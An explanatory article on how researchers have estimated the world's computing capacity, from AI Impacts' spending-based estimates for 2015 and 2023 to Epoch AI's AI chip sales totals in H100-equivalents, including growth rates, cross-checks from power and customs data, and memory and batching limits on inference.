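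There was no newer inventory to check this against, so Grace (2016), in *Mysteries of global hardware*, checked it against the world's wealth. Grace first tripled the range, to allow for two more years of growth, and treated an instruction as roughly equal to a floating-point operation. The cheapest hardware that AI Impacts had found cost $3 per gigaFLOP/s (a billion FLOP/s). At that price, the world's computers would have been worth

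3 × 10^22 × $3 / 10^9 ≈ $10^14

at the bottom of the range and $10^16 at the top. The world's total wealth was about $2.5 × 10^14, so computers would have made up 40% to 4,000% of it.

Comparing annual costs with annual income gives a similar result. If hardware lasts three years, $3 per gigaFLOP/s is $1 per gigaFLOP/s per year. Maintaining Naik's original 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP/s would then cost 13% to 1,300% of gross world product, the combined output of all the world's economies. Grace also considered whether most of the capacity might be in large, unusually cheap projects. But AI Impacts' *2015 FLOPS prices* puts the cost of Titan, an American supercomputer that combined graphics processors with ordinary ones, at about $97 million, or $5.51 per gigaFLOP/s, which is more than the $3 used above.

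### Turning dollars into FLOP/s

The same reasoning can produce an estimate of its own. Instead of counting devices and multiplying by the speed of each, a researcher can count dollars and multiply by the speed that each dollar buys:

capacity = sum over past years of (spending × FLOP/s per dollar × share still in use)

Hilbert and López describe estimating capacity from hardware spending as an alternative to their own method, and think the choice depends mainly on which data are available. Short, Bohn and Baru, three researchers in San Diego, had already used spending to estimate how much information company servers process. They had to assume that companies buy the most efficient servers for their needs. According to UCSD News' *Business Information Consumption* (2011), they also warned that their figure could be too low because industry sales reports left out the servers that Google, Microsoft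 and Yahoo built themselves from parts.

AI Impacts (2016) applied the method to all the world's hardware:

1. People spent between $300 billion and $1,500 billion on hardware in 2015.
2. At $3 per gigaFLOP/s, that would buy 1 × 10^20 to 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s.
3. If hardware lasts three years, and people bought as much in each of the two previous years, the total is 3 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

The spending range is wide because market researchers disagreed. For 2009, Statista, a data company, gave a figure of about $320 billion, while another firm, Research and Markets, gave $193 billion. Statista's own figures also rose from $418 billion for 2012 to $987 billion for 2013, and AI Impacts could not tell why.

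Step 3 overstates the total if people buy more capacity every year. If purchases grow by 25% a year, three years of them add up to 1 + 1/1.25 + 1/1.25², or 2.44 times the latest year's purchases, instead of 3 times. If purchases double every year, the total is only 1.75 times the latest year's. So for the same latest-year purchases, assuming faster growth gives a lower estimate of total capacity.

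Buyers who don't choose the cheapest hardware also get less capacity for their money. But some machines last longer than three years, and prices had probably fallen a little since AI Impacts collected them in April 2015. AI Impacts judged that these corrections would lower the estimate on balance, but by less than a factor of four. It therefore divided the bottom of the range by four, which gave 7.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, and left the top unchanged.

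AI Impacts then raised the minimum to 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, the figure it derived from the 2007 inventory, because it thought the world's capacity was unlikely to have shrunk. Hardware in the final range, 2 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s, would cost 0.3% to 1.9% of gross world product a year. Grace considered this a more plausible share than the one Naik's range implied. But a plausible share is weak support for the estimate, because the calculation started from spending on hardware and so was bound to produce an amount the world could afford.

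### Why growth seemed to collapse after 2007

AI Impacts' range is 1 to 7.5 times the 2007 total, or growth of 0–25% a year over nine years. Before 2007, general-purpose capacity had grown by 61% a year and application-specific capacity by 86%. The 0% is an artefact, since AI Impacts set its minimum equal to the 2007 total, but even 25% is far below the earlier rates. AI Impacts suggested that prices might have been falling more slowly, or that people might have cut their spending, but left the question open.

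The $3 price is a likely source of error. A November 2017 update to AI Impacts' *Current FLOPS prices* (2015) put the cheapest GPUs at $0.03 to $0.30 per gigaFLOP/s, 10 to 100 times less than in 2015. AI Impacts did not believe that prices had fallen so far in two years and blamed "error and noise". Some of the difference came from how the prices were calculated. The 2015 price was based on benchmark results and included the cost of the CPU that worked alongside each GPU, while the 2017 price was based on peak rates and the cost of the GPU alone. The 2015 benchmarks also used 64-bit numbers, and the lowest 2017 prices were for 32-bit arithmetic, which most GPUs do much faster.

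This table repeats AI Impacts' three steps with other prices, without the later corrections.

| Price per gigaFLOP/s | Capacity at the end of 2015 (FLOP/s) | Annual growth since 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| $3 | 3 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 | 5–25% |
| $1 | 9 × 10^20 to 4.5 × 10^21 | 18–42% |
| $0.30 | 3 × 10^21 to 1.5 × 10^22 | 35–62% |
| $0.03 | 3 × 10^22 to 1.5 × 10^23 | 75–109% |

A low enough price resolves the puzzle only if all hardware spending goes to the cheapest GPUs. Much of the money goes to disks, cases and ordinary processors, and the cheapest CPU in AI Impacts' 2015 data cost $11 per gigaFLOP/s. If only a tenth of spending buys chips at $0.03 per gigaFLOP/s and the rest adds almost no computing power, the estimated capacity is about the same as if all of it bought chips at $0.30.

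Spending on more expensive chips therefore cannot explain the slow growth, because correcting for it lowers the estimated growth even further. If half of the money had gone to CPUs at $11 and half to GPUs at $3, the world would have had 36% less capacity than AI Impacts calculated.

Mixed units are a more plausible explanation for the gap. At Nordhaus's rough rate of 0.32 floating-point operations per instruction, the 2007 total becomes 6.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is below AI Impacts' original minimum, and the implied growth is 2–42% a year. But units alone cannot explain the whole gap. The conversion lowers the 2007 total about threefold, while the original total would have to be 27 times too high for growth to have continued at 81% a year, even to the top of AI Impacts' range.

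GPUs also gave the earlier growth rate a one-time boost, because their share of capacity rose from at most 6% to 94%. But excluding GPUs, capacity still grew 59% a year, far above 25%.

The evidence for slower price declines is stronger. If spending is steady, capacity grows only as fast as the FLOP/s that a dollar buys. Several estimates of that rate are available for the years after 2005:

| Source | Hardware and period | Annual growth in performance per dollar |
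|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32% |
| Coyle and Hampton | GPUs, 2006–2015 | 39% |
| Coyle and Hampton | CPUs, 2005–2015 | 23% |
| AI Impacts | Cheapest GPUs, about 2011–2017 | 15–26% |

The first row comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance*, which found that FLOP/s per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years. The last row comes from AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing*, which gives an average of 78% a year for the previous 25 years. The paper acknowledges that its researchers looked for mistakes when a result seemed unbelievable, so the remaining mistakes probably favour believable results. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* also points to slow progress, since a new search found no GPU cheaper than the 2017 minimum of $0.03.

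Coyle and Hampton disagree about the timing, concluding that the cost of computation kept falling rapidly until the mid-2010s, counting GPUs and cloud computing. But their CPU series slows after 2005, and their GPU rate is far too low to sustain the old growth in capacity.

With FLOP/s per dollar rising by 32% a year, capacity could have kept growing at 86% a year only if spending had risen by 41% a year, or about 22-fold in nine years. Research and Markets put hardware revenue growth at 5.4% a year from 2005 to 2009. If that had continued, capacity would have grown by about 39% a year. Slower price declines therefore explain most of the drop from 86%, and the slowdown was probably real. They do not explain why AI Impacts' estimate implies growth of at most 25% a year. This suggests that the estimate's starting point, the 2007 total treated as FLOP/s, was too high.

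AI Impacts now marks the page as out of date and warns that it may have been inaccurate even for 2015.

### The 2023 estimate for GPUs and TPUs

AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023) used the spending method again, with better data and a narrower target. For each year, it multiplied the size of the GPU market by the FLOP/s a dollar bought and by the share of that year's GPUs that still worked, then added up the results. It took market sizes for 2017 to 2022 from consulting firms and prices from Epoch AI's dataset of 470 GPUs.

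| | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU market before 2017 | Exponential growth | Slow growth | No change from 2010 |
| GPU market in 2023 | Same as 2022 | Continued fast growth | Exponential growth |
| FLOP/s per dollar | Trend for machine-learning GPUs | Trend for all GPUs | Trend for the most cost-effective GPUs |
| Average life of a GPU | 3 years | 6 years | All since 2010 still exist |
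| GPUs (10^21 FLOP/s) | 1.40 | 3.95 | 7.71 |
| TPUs (10^21 FLOP/s) | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.063 |
| Total (10^21 FLOP/s) | 1.41 | 3.98 | 7.77 |

The GPU lifetimes are the most speculative part of the estimate. A study of the GPUs in Titan supports the three-year figure, while the six-year figure comes from anecdotes about how long GPUs last in heavy and moderate use. For its best guess, AI Impacts assumed that lifetimes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 years, so nearly all GPUs last three years, half last six, and about one in six lasts seven and a half.

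Google does not publish how many TPUs it owns. It reported 9 × 10^18 FLOP/s for one data centre, in Oklahoma, and AI Impacts used that as the low figure for all TPUs. For the high figure, AI Impacts assumed that each of the seven Google data centres with TPUs had the same capacity as the one in Oklahoma.

The total adds GPU speeds in FP32 to TPU speeds in BF16. AI Impacts justified this on the grounds that the two formats cover the same range of values, but that doesn't mean a chip runs equally fast in both. The total counts a fourth-generation TPU, at 275 teraFLOP/s, as roughly equal to four H100s at 67 teraFLOP/s each. With both chips in BF16, the H100 is 3.6 times as fast as the TPU. Mixing formats barely changes the total, because TPUs make up only 0.7% of it. Counting GPUs in FP32 matters more, because it leaves out the extra speed of their tensor cores, which do most AI computation.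 The figure of 3.98 × 10^21 is therefore a poor estimate of how much AI computing the world's GPUs could have done.

In December 2024 AI Impacts added a notice that the analysis had not distinguished typical from maximum performance, and that its figures probably reflect the maximum.

As a check, AI Impacts compared the total with the training of PaLM, a large language model from Google. Training took 2.56 × 10^24 FLOP over 64 days, an average of

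2.56 × 10^24 / (64 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 4.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

PaLM used about 0.01% of the estimated total of 3.98 × 10^21, a share AI Impacts considered plausible. This is weak evidence for the estimate, because a total ten times smaller or larger would make the share 0.1% or 0.001%, and neither is obviously wrong. The comparison is also between a rate Google achieved in practice and a peak rate. PaLM is a somewhat stronger check on the TPU estimate, because it ran on TPUs and used the equivalent of 1.6% of their estimated combined peak.

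The 2023 estimate also helps with the growth puzzle, because it makes it likely that the GPU figure in Hilbert and López's 2007 inventory is several times too high when read as FLOP/s. At 32% a year, FLOP/s per dollar rose about 64-fold between the end of 2007 and early 2023. If spending on GPUs had stayed flat, the GPUs of 2007 would have had about 6 × 10^19 FLOP/s, a third of the inventory's 1.84 × 10^20 instructions per second. Spending grew, so the 2007 figure should be lower still. Even AI Impacts' high estimate for 2023 would give only 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s on the same assumptions.

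The same calculation gives at most about 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s for GPUs at the end of 2015, which is within AI Impacts' original range. Two large errors may have cancelled out in the original estimate. The $3 price made it too low, and the assumption that all hardware spending went to cheap GPUs made it too high.

### What a spending check can catch

Budgets can rule out estimates of capacity that nobody could have paid for, but the limit is only as reliable as the hardware price used to calculate it. The bottom of Grace's updated range, 3 × 10^22 FLOP/s, would have cost $0.9 trillion to $9 trillion at $0.03 to $0.30 per gigaFLOP/s. That is 0.4–4% of the world's wealth, so Grace's objection no longer rules it out. The top of the range would still have cost 36–360% of the world's wealth. The better argument against the bottom of Naik's range is that AI Impacts' estimate for 2023, nine years later,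 is still below 10^22 FLOP/s.

A budget limit can't rule out guesses that are too low. In May 2026 DeLong guessed that all the world's computers could do about 10^22 8-bit operations per second, of which supercomputers, busy cloud servers and well-run company systems had perhaps 4 × 10^20. The world could easily afford that much hardware. But Epoch AI's estimate for a single AI data centre, Colossus 2, is 2.2 × 10^21, more than five times DeLong's figure for the whole group.

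A result can also look right by accident. A reader asked Grace whether the 2007 inventory was affordable too. Grace multiplied its 2 × 10^14 MIPS by half a cent per MIPS and got $1 trillion, or 1.5% of gross world product, which seemed reasonable. The spending method appears to confirm the inventory's total of 2 × 10^20 instructions per second. Hardware revenue in 2007 was roughly $174 billion to $320 billion, and three years of purchases at half a cent per MIPS come to 1.0–1.9 × 10^20 instructions per second.

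But the half-cent price seems to come from data on CPUs, while nearly all of the 2007 capacity was in GPUs. The other devices in the inventory totaled only 12 × 10^18 instructions per second. The spending method overestimates that by a factor of 9 to 16, so its agreement with the full total is probably a coincidence.

Sales data also omit some hardware, so Google's TPUs needed a separate estimate in 2023. The consulting firms' reports are behind paywalls, and AI Impacts had to infer from a sample that one report included the GPUs built into Apple's devices. If the firms counted only separate graphics cards, the 2023 estimate could be far too low.

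A more accurate calculation would use the average price that buyers paid instead of the best price available. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* reports that in the first quarter of 2023, buyers spent $0.76 billion on Nvidia A100s, $1.83 billion on H100s and H200s, and $1.19 billion on other AI chips. A dollar spent on A100s bought 0.63 times as much performance as a dollar spent on an H100 at its 2025 price. The ratio was 0.80 for H100s and H200s and 1.28 for the other chips. The average, weighted by spending, is 0.92. Pricing every purchase at the best rate would have overstated the capacity added that quarter by 40%.

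Average performance per dollar also changes unevenly. Epoch AI finds that it has risen by about 49% a year since 2023, but it was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A smooth price trend, like the one in AI Impacts' 2023 estimate, would miss both the flat period and the doubling.

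## Estimating world AI capacity from chip sales

Epoch AI has applied the spending method to only the specialised chips in AI data centres. It estimates how many of each chip model the main designers have sold, multiplies each number by the chip's peak rate and adds up the results. Its *AI Chip Sales* covers Nvidia from 2022, Google from around the beginning of 2023, and Amazon, AMD and Huawei from 2024. Each chip model has its own price, so the total does not depend on a single figure for FLOP/s per dollar, unlike AI Impacts' estimate for 2015.

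### H100-equivalents

Epoch AI gives the total in H100-equivalents (H100e). For each type of chip,

H100e = number of chips × (peak rate of the chip / peak rate of an H100)

with both rates for dense 8-bit arithmetic. Google's TPUv7 can do about 4.6 × 10^15 operations per second and the H100 1.979 × 10^15, so a TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100e and a million of them as 2.3 million. An A100 counts as 0.32. The H20, a much slower version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, counts as 0.15.

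Epoch AI chose 8-bit numbers because it believes the major AI companies now use them widely to train and run models. Other formats usually give similar ratios between chips. Nvidia's B200 and B300 both count as about 2.5 H100e, although the B300 is faster with 4-bit numbers.

Some forecasters also set a minimum speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario about the near future of AI, leaves out chips with less than about a quarter of an H100's performance. That would exclude the H20, Google's TPU v5e and Amazon's first Trainium chip, but together these make up only about 5% of Epoch AI's total.

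### Nvidia and AMD

For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts from revenue:

number of chips = revenue from AI computing × share of the model / average price

Nvidia reports the revenue every quarter. It came to $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, up from about $11.3 billion two years earlier. Nvidia does not consistently break this down by chip model, so Epoch AI infers each model's share of revenue from what executives tell investors. Prices come from press reports and analysts. For the H100 and its successor, the H200, Epoch AI uses a range of $25,000 to $32,000 in 2024, so $10 billion in sales of these models corresponds to between 310,000 and 400,000 chips.

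The revenue also includes some complete servers, although other companies assemble most of them. An eight-chip H100 server costs 38% more than the chips alone, according to one estimate. Epoch AI widened its price ranges to allow for this.

In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 6 million Blackwell chips outside China by October. The Blackwell figure counts the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately, so it equals 3 million chips as usually counted. These figures provide a check on Epoch AI's model, which gave 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. In H100 equivalents, the model's total is about 7% below Huang's, because its overestimate of Hoppers partly offsets its underestimate of Blackwells.

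Huang also said that the Hoppers had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI had attributed about $126 billion of revenue to them. Huang may have rounded his figure, or some of the $126 billion may have come from servers and cheaper chips.

AMD's accounts are harder to use because they combine AI chips with ordinary server processors. AMD has said that its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, and that sales of one series passed $1 billion in the second quarter of that year. Epoch AI relies on these two statements and fills in the other quarters from product launches and executives' comments. It estimates that AI chips made up 25% to 40% of AMD's data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2025, when US export rules blocked one chip and another sold poorly.

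### Google, Amazon and the Chinese designers

Google has mostly kept its TPUs for its own data centres, so there are few sales to outsiders to count. But it buys the chips from Broadcom, which handles their production and reports its own revenue. For 2025, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI hardware, of which about 65%, or $13 billion, came from custom processors.
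2. Google accounted for roughly 90% of that, or $12 billion.
3. A TPUv7 costs Broadcom about $5,000 to make. Broadcom probably keeps about 60% of the price as gross profit, so Google pays $5,000 / (1 − 0.6), or about $12,500. Epoch AI's median is $12,000.
4. Dividing Google's spending by the average price of the TPUs it bought gives the number of chips.

The average price depends on how many of each model Broadcom made, which neither company publishes. The older TPU v6e costs Google about $4,100. Google would have bought 2.9 million chips if it had spent all $12 billion on the v6e, or 1 million if it had spent it all on the v7. The total computing power would have been similar, at 2.7 million H100e for the v6e and 2.3 million for the v7.

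Epoch AI at first greatly overestimated the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Its *AI Chip Sales Documentation* put 1.3 million of them in two data centres built by Amazon and the AI company Anthropic, and assumed that these were about half of the total. That gave about 2.5 million chips, and Epoch AI was relatively confident that the true number was above 2 million. In February 2026 Amazon told investors that it was 1.4 million. The error was equal to about 0.7 million H100e, or 5% of Epoch AI's world total at the time. Epoch AI now uses Amazon's number, although Amazon said only that the chips had "landed", which could mean delivered or already running.

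For Huawei, Epoch AI combines other analysts' estimates, which disagree. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 of the older Ascend 910B and 653,000 of the newer 910C. Bernstein, an investment research firm, expected 350,000 of each, and the US Commerce Department estimated only 200,000 Ascend chips in all. Epoch AI chose a figure close to SemiAnalysis's because that firm's work was the most detailed. It later added another Chinese designer, Cambricon, whose annual report implies sales of about 110,000 AI chips in 2025. Each of these chips equals only 0.26 H100e, so they barely affect the world total.

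### Uncertainty and retired chips

Epoch AI uses simulations to estimate the uncertainty in its chip counts. For each unknown, such as a price or a chip model's share of revenue, it chooses a range of plausible values. A program picks a value from every range, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. Epoch AI reports the median result and the interval that contains the middle 90% of results. Most of these intervals run from about two-thirds of the median to 1.5 times the median. Estimates for new products are less certain. For the TPUv7 in the third quarter of 2025, the interval runs from 24,000 to 78,000 chips.

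The simulations cover only the errors that the researchers thought to include. For Huawei's 2025 chips, the interval is 450,000 to 620,000 H100e. This excludes Bernstein's estimate, which Epoch AI considered and which works out to about 390,000.

Epoch AI does not explicitly account for retired chips. GPU lifetime was the most speculative assumption in AI Impacts' 2023 estimate, but it has little effect on Epoch AI's total. Chips sold in 2022 provide about 0.28 million H100e, or 1.4% of the capacity sold by the end of 2025. Excluding all chips sold in 2022 and 2023 would lower the total by 8%. Retirements would matter more if sales stopped growing, because old chips would then make up a larger share of the stock.

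### The totals

Epoch AI released its AI chip sales data on 8 January 2026. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put cumulative capacity at more than 15 million H100 equivalents. The H100 itself was already in decline and brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

By May the estimate had risen by about 5 million H100e, to about 20 million, mostly because it included more sales from late 2025. The January data for Nvidia and Google ended around October 2025, while Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) counted sales to the end of that year. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives Nvidia's sales in the last quarter of 2025 as 2.96 million H100e, or 65.5% of the total for the designers it included, so that total was about 4.5 million.

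Epoch AI updated the sales data again on 24 November 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the total would grow from about 16 million H100e at the end of September 2025 to about 42 million a year later. Adding up quarterly sales gives about the same total. If quarterly sales grew from 4.5 million at 2.5 times a year, the next three quarters added about 22 million to the 20 million already sold. Both calculations use the same underlying data, so their agreement shows only that the published growth rates are consistent.

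Not all of these chips are running, because Epoch AI counts delivered chips and installation takes time. The cloud company CoreWeave said in 2025 that it needed about three months to install chips. Assuming a delay of one quarter, about 16 million of the 20 million H100e were operating at the end of 2025, or about 12 million if the delay was two quarters.

The total also excludes ordinary processors, phones, consumer graphics cards and the chips in self-driving cars. It leaves out some AI chips too, including those Meta and Microsoft design for themselves and those from Intel and start-ups such as Cerebras. Epoch AI thinks these missing AI chips probably make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. It did limited research on most of them and relies partly on the argument that any of their designers would have attracted more attention if it were as large as AMD.

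### How number format changes the comparison with earlier totals

Multiplying a figure in H100e by the H100's peak rate in a particular number format gives FLOP/s. This table converts the January figure of 15 million H100e and compares it with Hilbert and López's total for 2007 (1.96 × 10^20 instructions per second, treated as FLOP/s) and AI Impacts' total for early 2023 (3.98 × 10^21 FLOP/s).

| Format | One H100 (FLOP/s) | 15 million H100e (FLOP/s) | Relative to 2007 | Relative to 2023 |
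|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 1.98 × 10^15 | 3.0 × 10^22 | 151 times | 7.5 times |
| 16-bit | 9.9 × 10^14 | 1.5 × 10^22 | 76 times | 3.7 times |
| 32-bit, ordinary circuits | 6.7 × 10^13 | 1.0 × 10^21 | 5 times | 0.25 times |

The same chips imply that computing capacity grew 32% a year in 8-bit arithmetic, 27% in 16-bit and about 10% in 32-bit over the 18 years from 2007. The 32-bit figure is probably too high, because Blackwell chips do less than half as much 32-bit arithmetic per H100-equivalent as an H100.

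AI Impacts' total for early 2023 covers the whole GPU market, while Epoch AI's later total covers only AI chips. The later total is therefore three-quarters lower in 32-bit arithmetic, although capacity did not fall. The Nvidia AI chips that Epoch AI had recorded by March 2023 come to about 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic, less than 1% of AI Impacts' total. Nearly all of that total must have been in other hardware, such as gaming cards.

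Epoch AI's series avoids both problems because it counts the same kind of chip in the same format throughout. It grows 40-fold, from about 0.4 million H100e in March 2023 to 16 million in September 2025. This somewhat overstates the growth because the earlier figure omits chips sold before 2022 and chips from several designers.

### Stock, flow and published growth rates

Published growth rates for AI computing range from 2.3 to 3.3 times a year, partly because they describe different things.

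| What is growing | Growth per year | Period | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock of Nvidia chips | 2.3 times | Since 2019 | 16-bit |
| "Total available computing capacity", fitted to quarterly sales | 3.3 times | 2022 to 2025 | 8-bit |
| Quarterly sales of AI chips | 2.5 times | Since 2024 | 8-bit |
| Stock of AI chips | About 3 times | 2025 | 8-bit |
| Leading AI supercomputers | 2.5 times | 2019 to 2025 | 16-bit |
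| Largest single data centre | 3.3 times | Since August 2024 | 8-bit |

The stock is all the capacity sold so far, and the flow is what companies add in a quarter or a year. If the flow grows at a constant rate for long enough, the stock grows at the same rate. When the flow's growth slows, the stock's growth takes time to slow too. In Epoch AI's January data, the stock was about 1.6 million H100e at the end of 2023, and sales in 2024 raised it by 5.3 million to 6.9 million. Epoch AI estimates that additions in 2025 were 2.7 times as large, or about 14 million. The stock therefore roughly tripled to 21 million, growing faster than the flow.

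Epoch AI describes its rate of 3.3 (90% interval: 2.7 to 4.1) as growth in total capacity, but it fitted the trend to quarterly sales, so the rate measures growth in sales rather than total capacity. The sales data include 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Quarterly sales rose nearly sixfold, from about 91,000 H100e at the end of 2022 to 534,000 a year later. A trend that starts in 2024 gives 2.5 instead of 3.3, mainly because it leaves out that surge.

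Missing data may also have raised the 3.3 figure. The series includes Amazon, AMD and Huawei only from the first quarter of 2024, when they account for about 25% of the H100e sold. Adding them raises recorded sales by a third. If the three had held the same share from the start, the trend would be about 3.0 times a year. Epoch AI considers the effect minimal because it believes their share was smaller in earlier years.

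Growth may have slowed further since 2024. Epoch AI finds some evidence of this, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had begun to ship its next generation, Rubin, but had recorded no revenue from it by the end of July 2026.

The choice of growth rate matters for forecasts. Starting from 42 million H100e, capacity would reach about 660 million in three years if it grew 2.5 times a year, and about 1.5 billion if it grew 3.3 times a year.

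### The AI supercomputer study

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers about 500 systems from 2019 to 2025 and finds that the performance of the leading ones grew 2.5-fold a year. The number of chips in them grew 1.6-fold a year, according to Superintelligence's *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*, and better chips account for the remaining factor of about 1.6. Over six years, performance rose about 240-fold, with a factor of 17 from more chips and a factor of 15 from better ones.

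Epoch AI reports that the cost of the leading machines doubled every 13 months, which means it grew about 1.9-fold a year. Performance grew 2.5-fold a year, so performance per dollar rose about 32% a year (2.5 ÷ 1.9 ≈ 1.32), the same rate that Epoch AI found for GPUs between 2006 and 2021.

These figures describe the largest machines, which can grow faster or slower than the world's total capacity. If companies moved their existing chips into fewer, larger systems, the leading machines would grow while the total stayed the same. The dataset also covers only 10–20% of the world's GPU-cluster performance. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI* lists that coverage as a limitation of the 3.3-fold growth rate, but that rate comes from chip sales, which cover most of the market.

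Coverage of China is particularly weak. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's cluster data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems and little is known about the rest.

### Checks from buildings, power and customs records

Counting chips in data centres can show that a sales estimate is too low, because data centres cannot contain more chips than designers have sold. The sites on Epoch AI's list hold roughly half of the estimated total, so the estimate passes this test. The count is much less useful for detecting an estimate that is too high, since the missing chips could be in sites that Epoch AI has not found. The Trainium2 estimate was too high, and only a disclosure from Amazon revealed the error.

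Electricity use gives a rough check. Epoch AI multiplied the number of chips behind its first total by their maximum power draw and got more than 10 gigawatts. Cooling, networking and other equipment roughly double a data centre's power draw, so 15 million H100e would need about 20 gigawatts, or 1,300 watts each. By comparison, Epoch AI says the Amazon and Anthropic site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 gigawatts for 700,000 H100e, or 1,600 watts each. OpenAI reported 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to 1.7 million H100e, or 1,100 watts each.

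These figures are close, but they are not independent, because the estimate from OpenAI's power relies on sales data for the mix of chips, though not for the total number. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* assumes that OpenAI added the different Nvidia chips in the same proportions as Nvidia sold them a few months earlier. Combining rental prices with OpenAI's reported spending of $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025 gives a broadly similar estimate of its capacity.

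Spending by the largest cloud companies is a better check on growth. Their capital expenditure rose by about 70% a year. If performance per dollar improves by 30% a year, Epoch AI's long-run figure, the companies can buy 1.7 × 1.3, or about 2.2, times as much new capacity each year as the year before. With the 49% improvement that Epoch AI has measured since 2023, they can buy 2.5 times as much, which matches the growth in quarterly sales. The match is only approximate because the spending figures include buildings and other equipment.

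Customs records help show where the chips went. Epoch AI combined them with domestic production data and estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. However, the records are a poor way to count chips because, as World Trade Atlas points out, customs product codes do not distinguish AI chips from ordinary processors and computers.

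Trading partners' records can also differ. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the $3.2 billion gap consistent with smuggling. At $25,000 per chip, that amount would buy at most 128,000 H100s. Smuggling does not change the world total, because Epoch AI counts a chip when its designer sells it. But if China's share was 10% of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, 128,000 H100e would be about 6% of that share.

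## How memory, communication and utilisation limit peak rates

A chip reaches its peak rate only when memory delivers numbers as fast as the arithmetic circuits can use them. Large models also run on many chips at once, and these have to wait for one another's results. Two systems with the same number of H100-equivalents can therefore do very different amounts of useful work.

### The roofline model

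Engineers estimate how much memory slows a chip with the roofline model:

attainable rate = the smaller of (peak rate) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte moved)

NVIDIA's *AI Model Co-Design*, a guide for model developers, calls the number of operations per byte a program's arithmetic intensity. The attainable rate rises with arithmetic intensity until it reaches the peak rate, then stays flat.

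Language models write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the simplest design, the chip uses every weight once for each token, in one multiplication and one addition. An 8-bit weight occupies one byte, so with a single user the chip does two operations per byte. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* gives the H100's memory bandwidth as 3.35 terabytes per second, so the attainable rate is

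2 × 3.35 × 10^12 = 6.7 × 10^12 operations per second,

or about 0.3% of the chip's 8-bit peak. A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights would fill 70 of the H100's 80 gigabytes. Reading them takes 21 milliseconds per token, while the arithmetic takes only 0.07, so the user gets at most 48 tokens per second. A chip with twice the peak rate and the same memory would be no faster.

Batching lets a chip that serves several users at once read each weight once and use it for all of them.

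| Users served at once | Operations per byte | Attainable rate (operations per second) | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6.7 × 10^12 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 20 | 6.7 × 10^13 | 3.4% |
| 100 | 200 | 6.7 × 10^14 | 34% |
| 295 or more | 591 or more | 1.98 × 10^15 | 100% |

Training usually falls in the last row, because the chips process thousands of tokens for each time they read the weights.

Chips now need to perform more operations per byte of data to reach their peak rates than they used to. In 2023 Epoch AI found that computing performance had been doubling every 2.3 years and memory bandwidth only every 4.1 years. At those rates, performance grows about 20-fold in ten years and bandwidth about fivefold. Engineers call this widening gap the memory wall.

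### What each user adds

Conversations in a batch cannot share everything, because each needs its own KV cache. This cache stores intermediate results so that the model does not have to process the earlier text again for every new token. It sits in the chip's main memory and grows with the length of the conversation.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through the effect for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. Each user sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000. The rack first processes the input tokens together (prefill), which is mostly arithmetic. It then produces the output one token at a time (decoding), which is mostly reading from memory.

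With 4-bit weights, the model occupies 500 gigabytes. The rack reads 576 terabytes per second, so each pass through the weights takes 0.87 milliseconds, and 1,000 passes take about 869, however many users there are. Each user adds about 0.5 milliseconds of cache reading and 1.5 of arithmetic. The rack can do arithmetic for one batch while it reads memory for another, so the time for a batch of B users, in milliseconds, is

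time = the larger of (1.5 × B) and (869 + 0.5 × B)

| Users | Time for the batch | Output tokens per second, all users | Per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 seconds | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 0.92 seconds | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 869 | 1.30 seconds | 667,000 | 767 |
| 2,000 | 3.00 seconds | 667,000 | 333 |

Above 869 users, the total output rate stops rising and each user's text arrives more slowly. With 25,000 input tokens per user, this happens at 130 users.

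Operators can also generate more tokens from each pass through the weights. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

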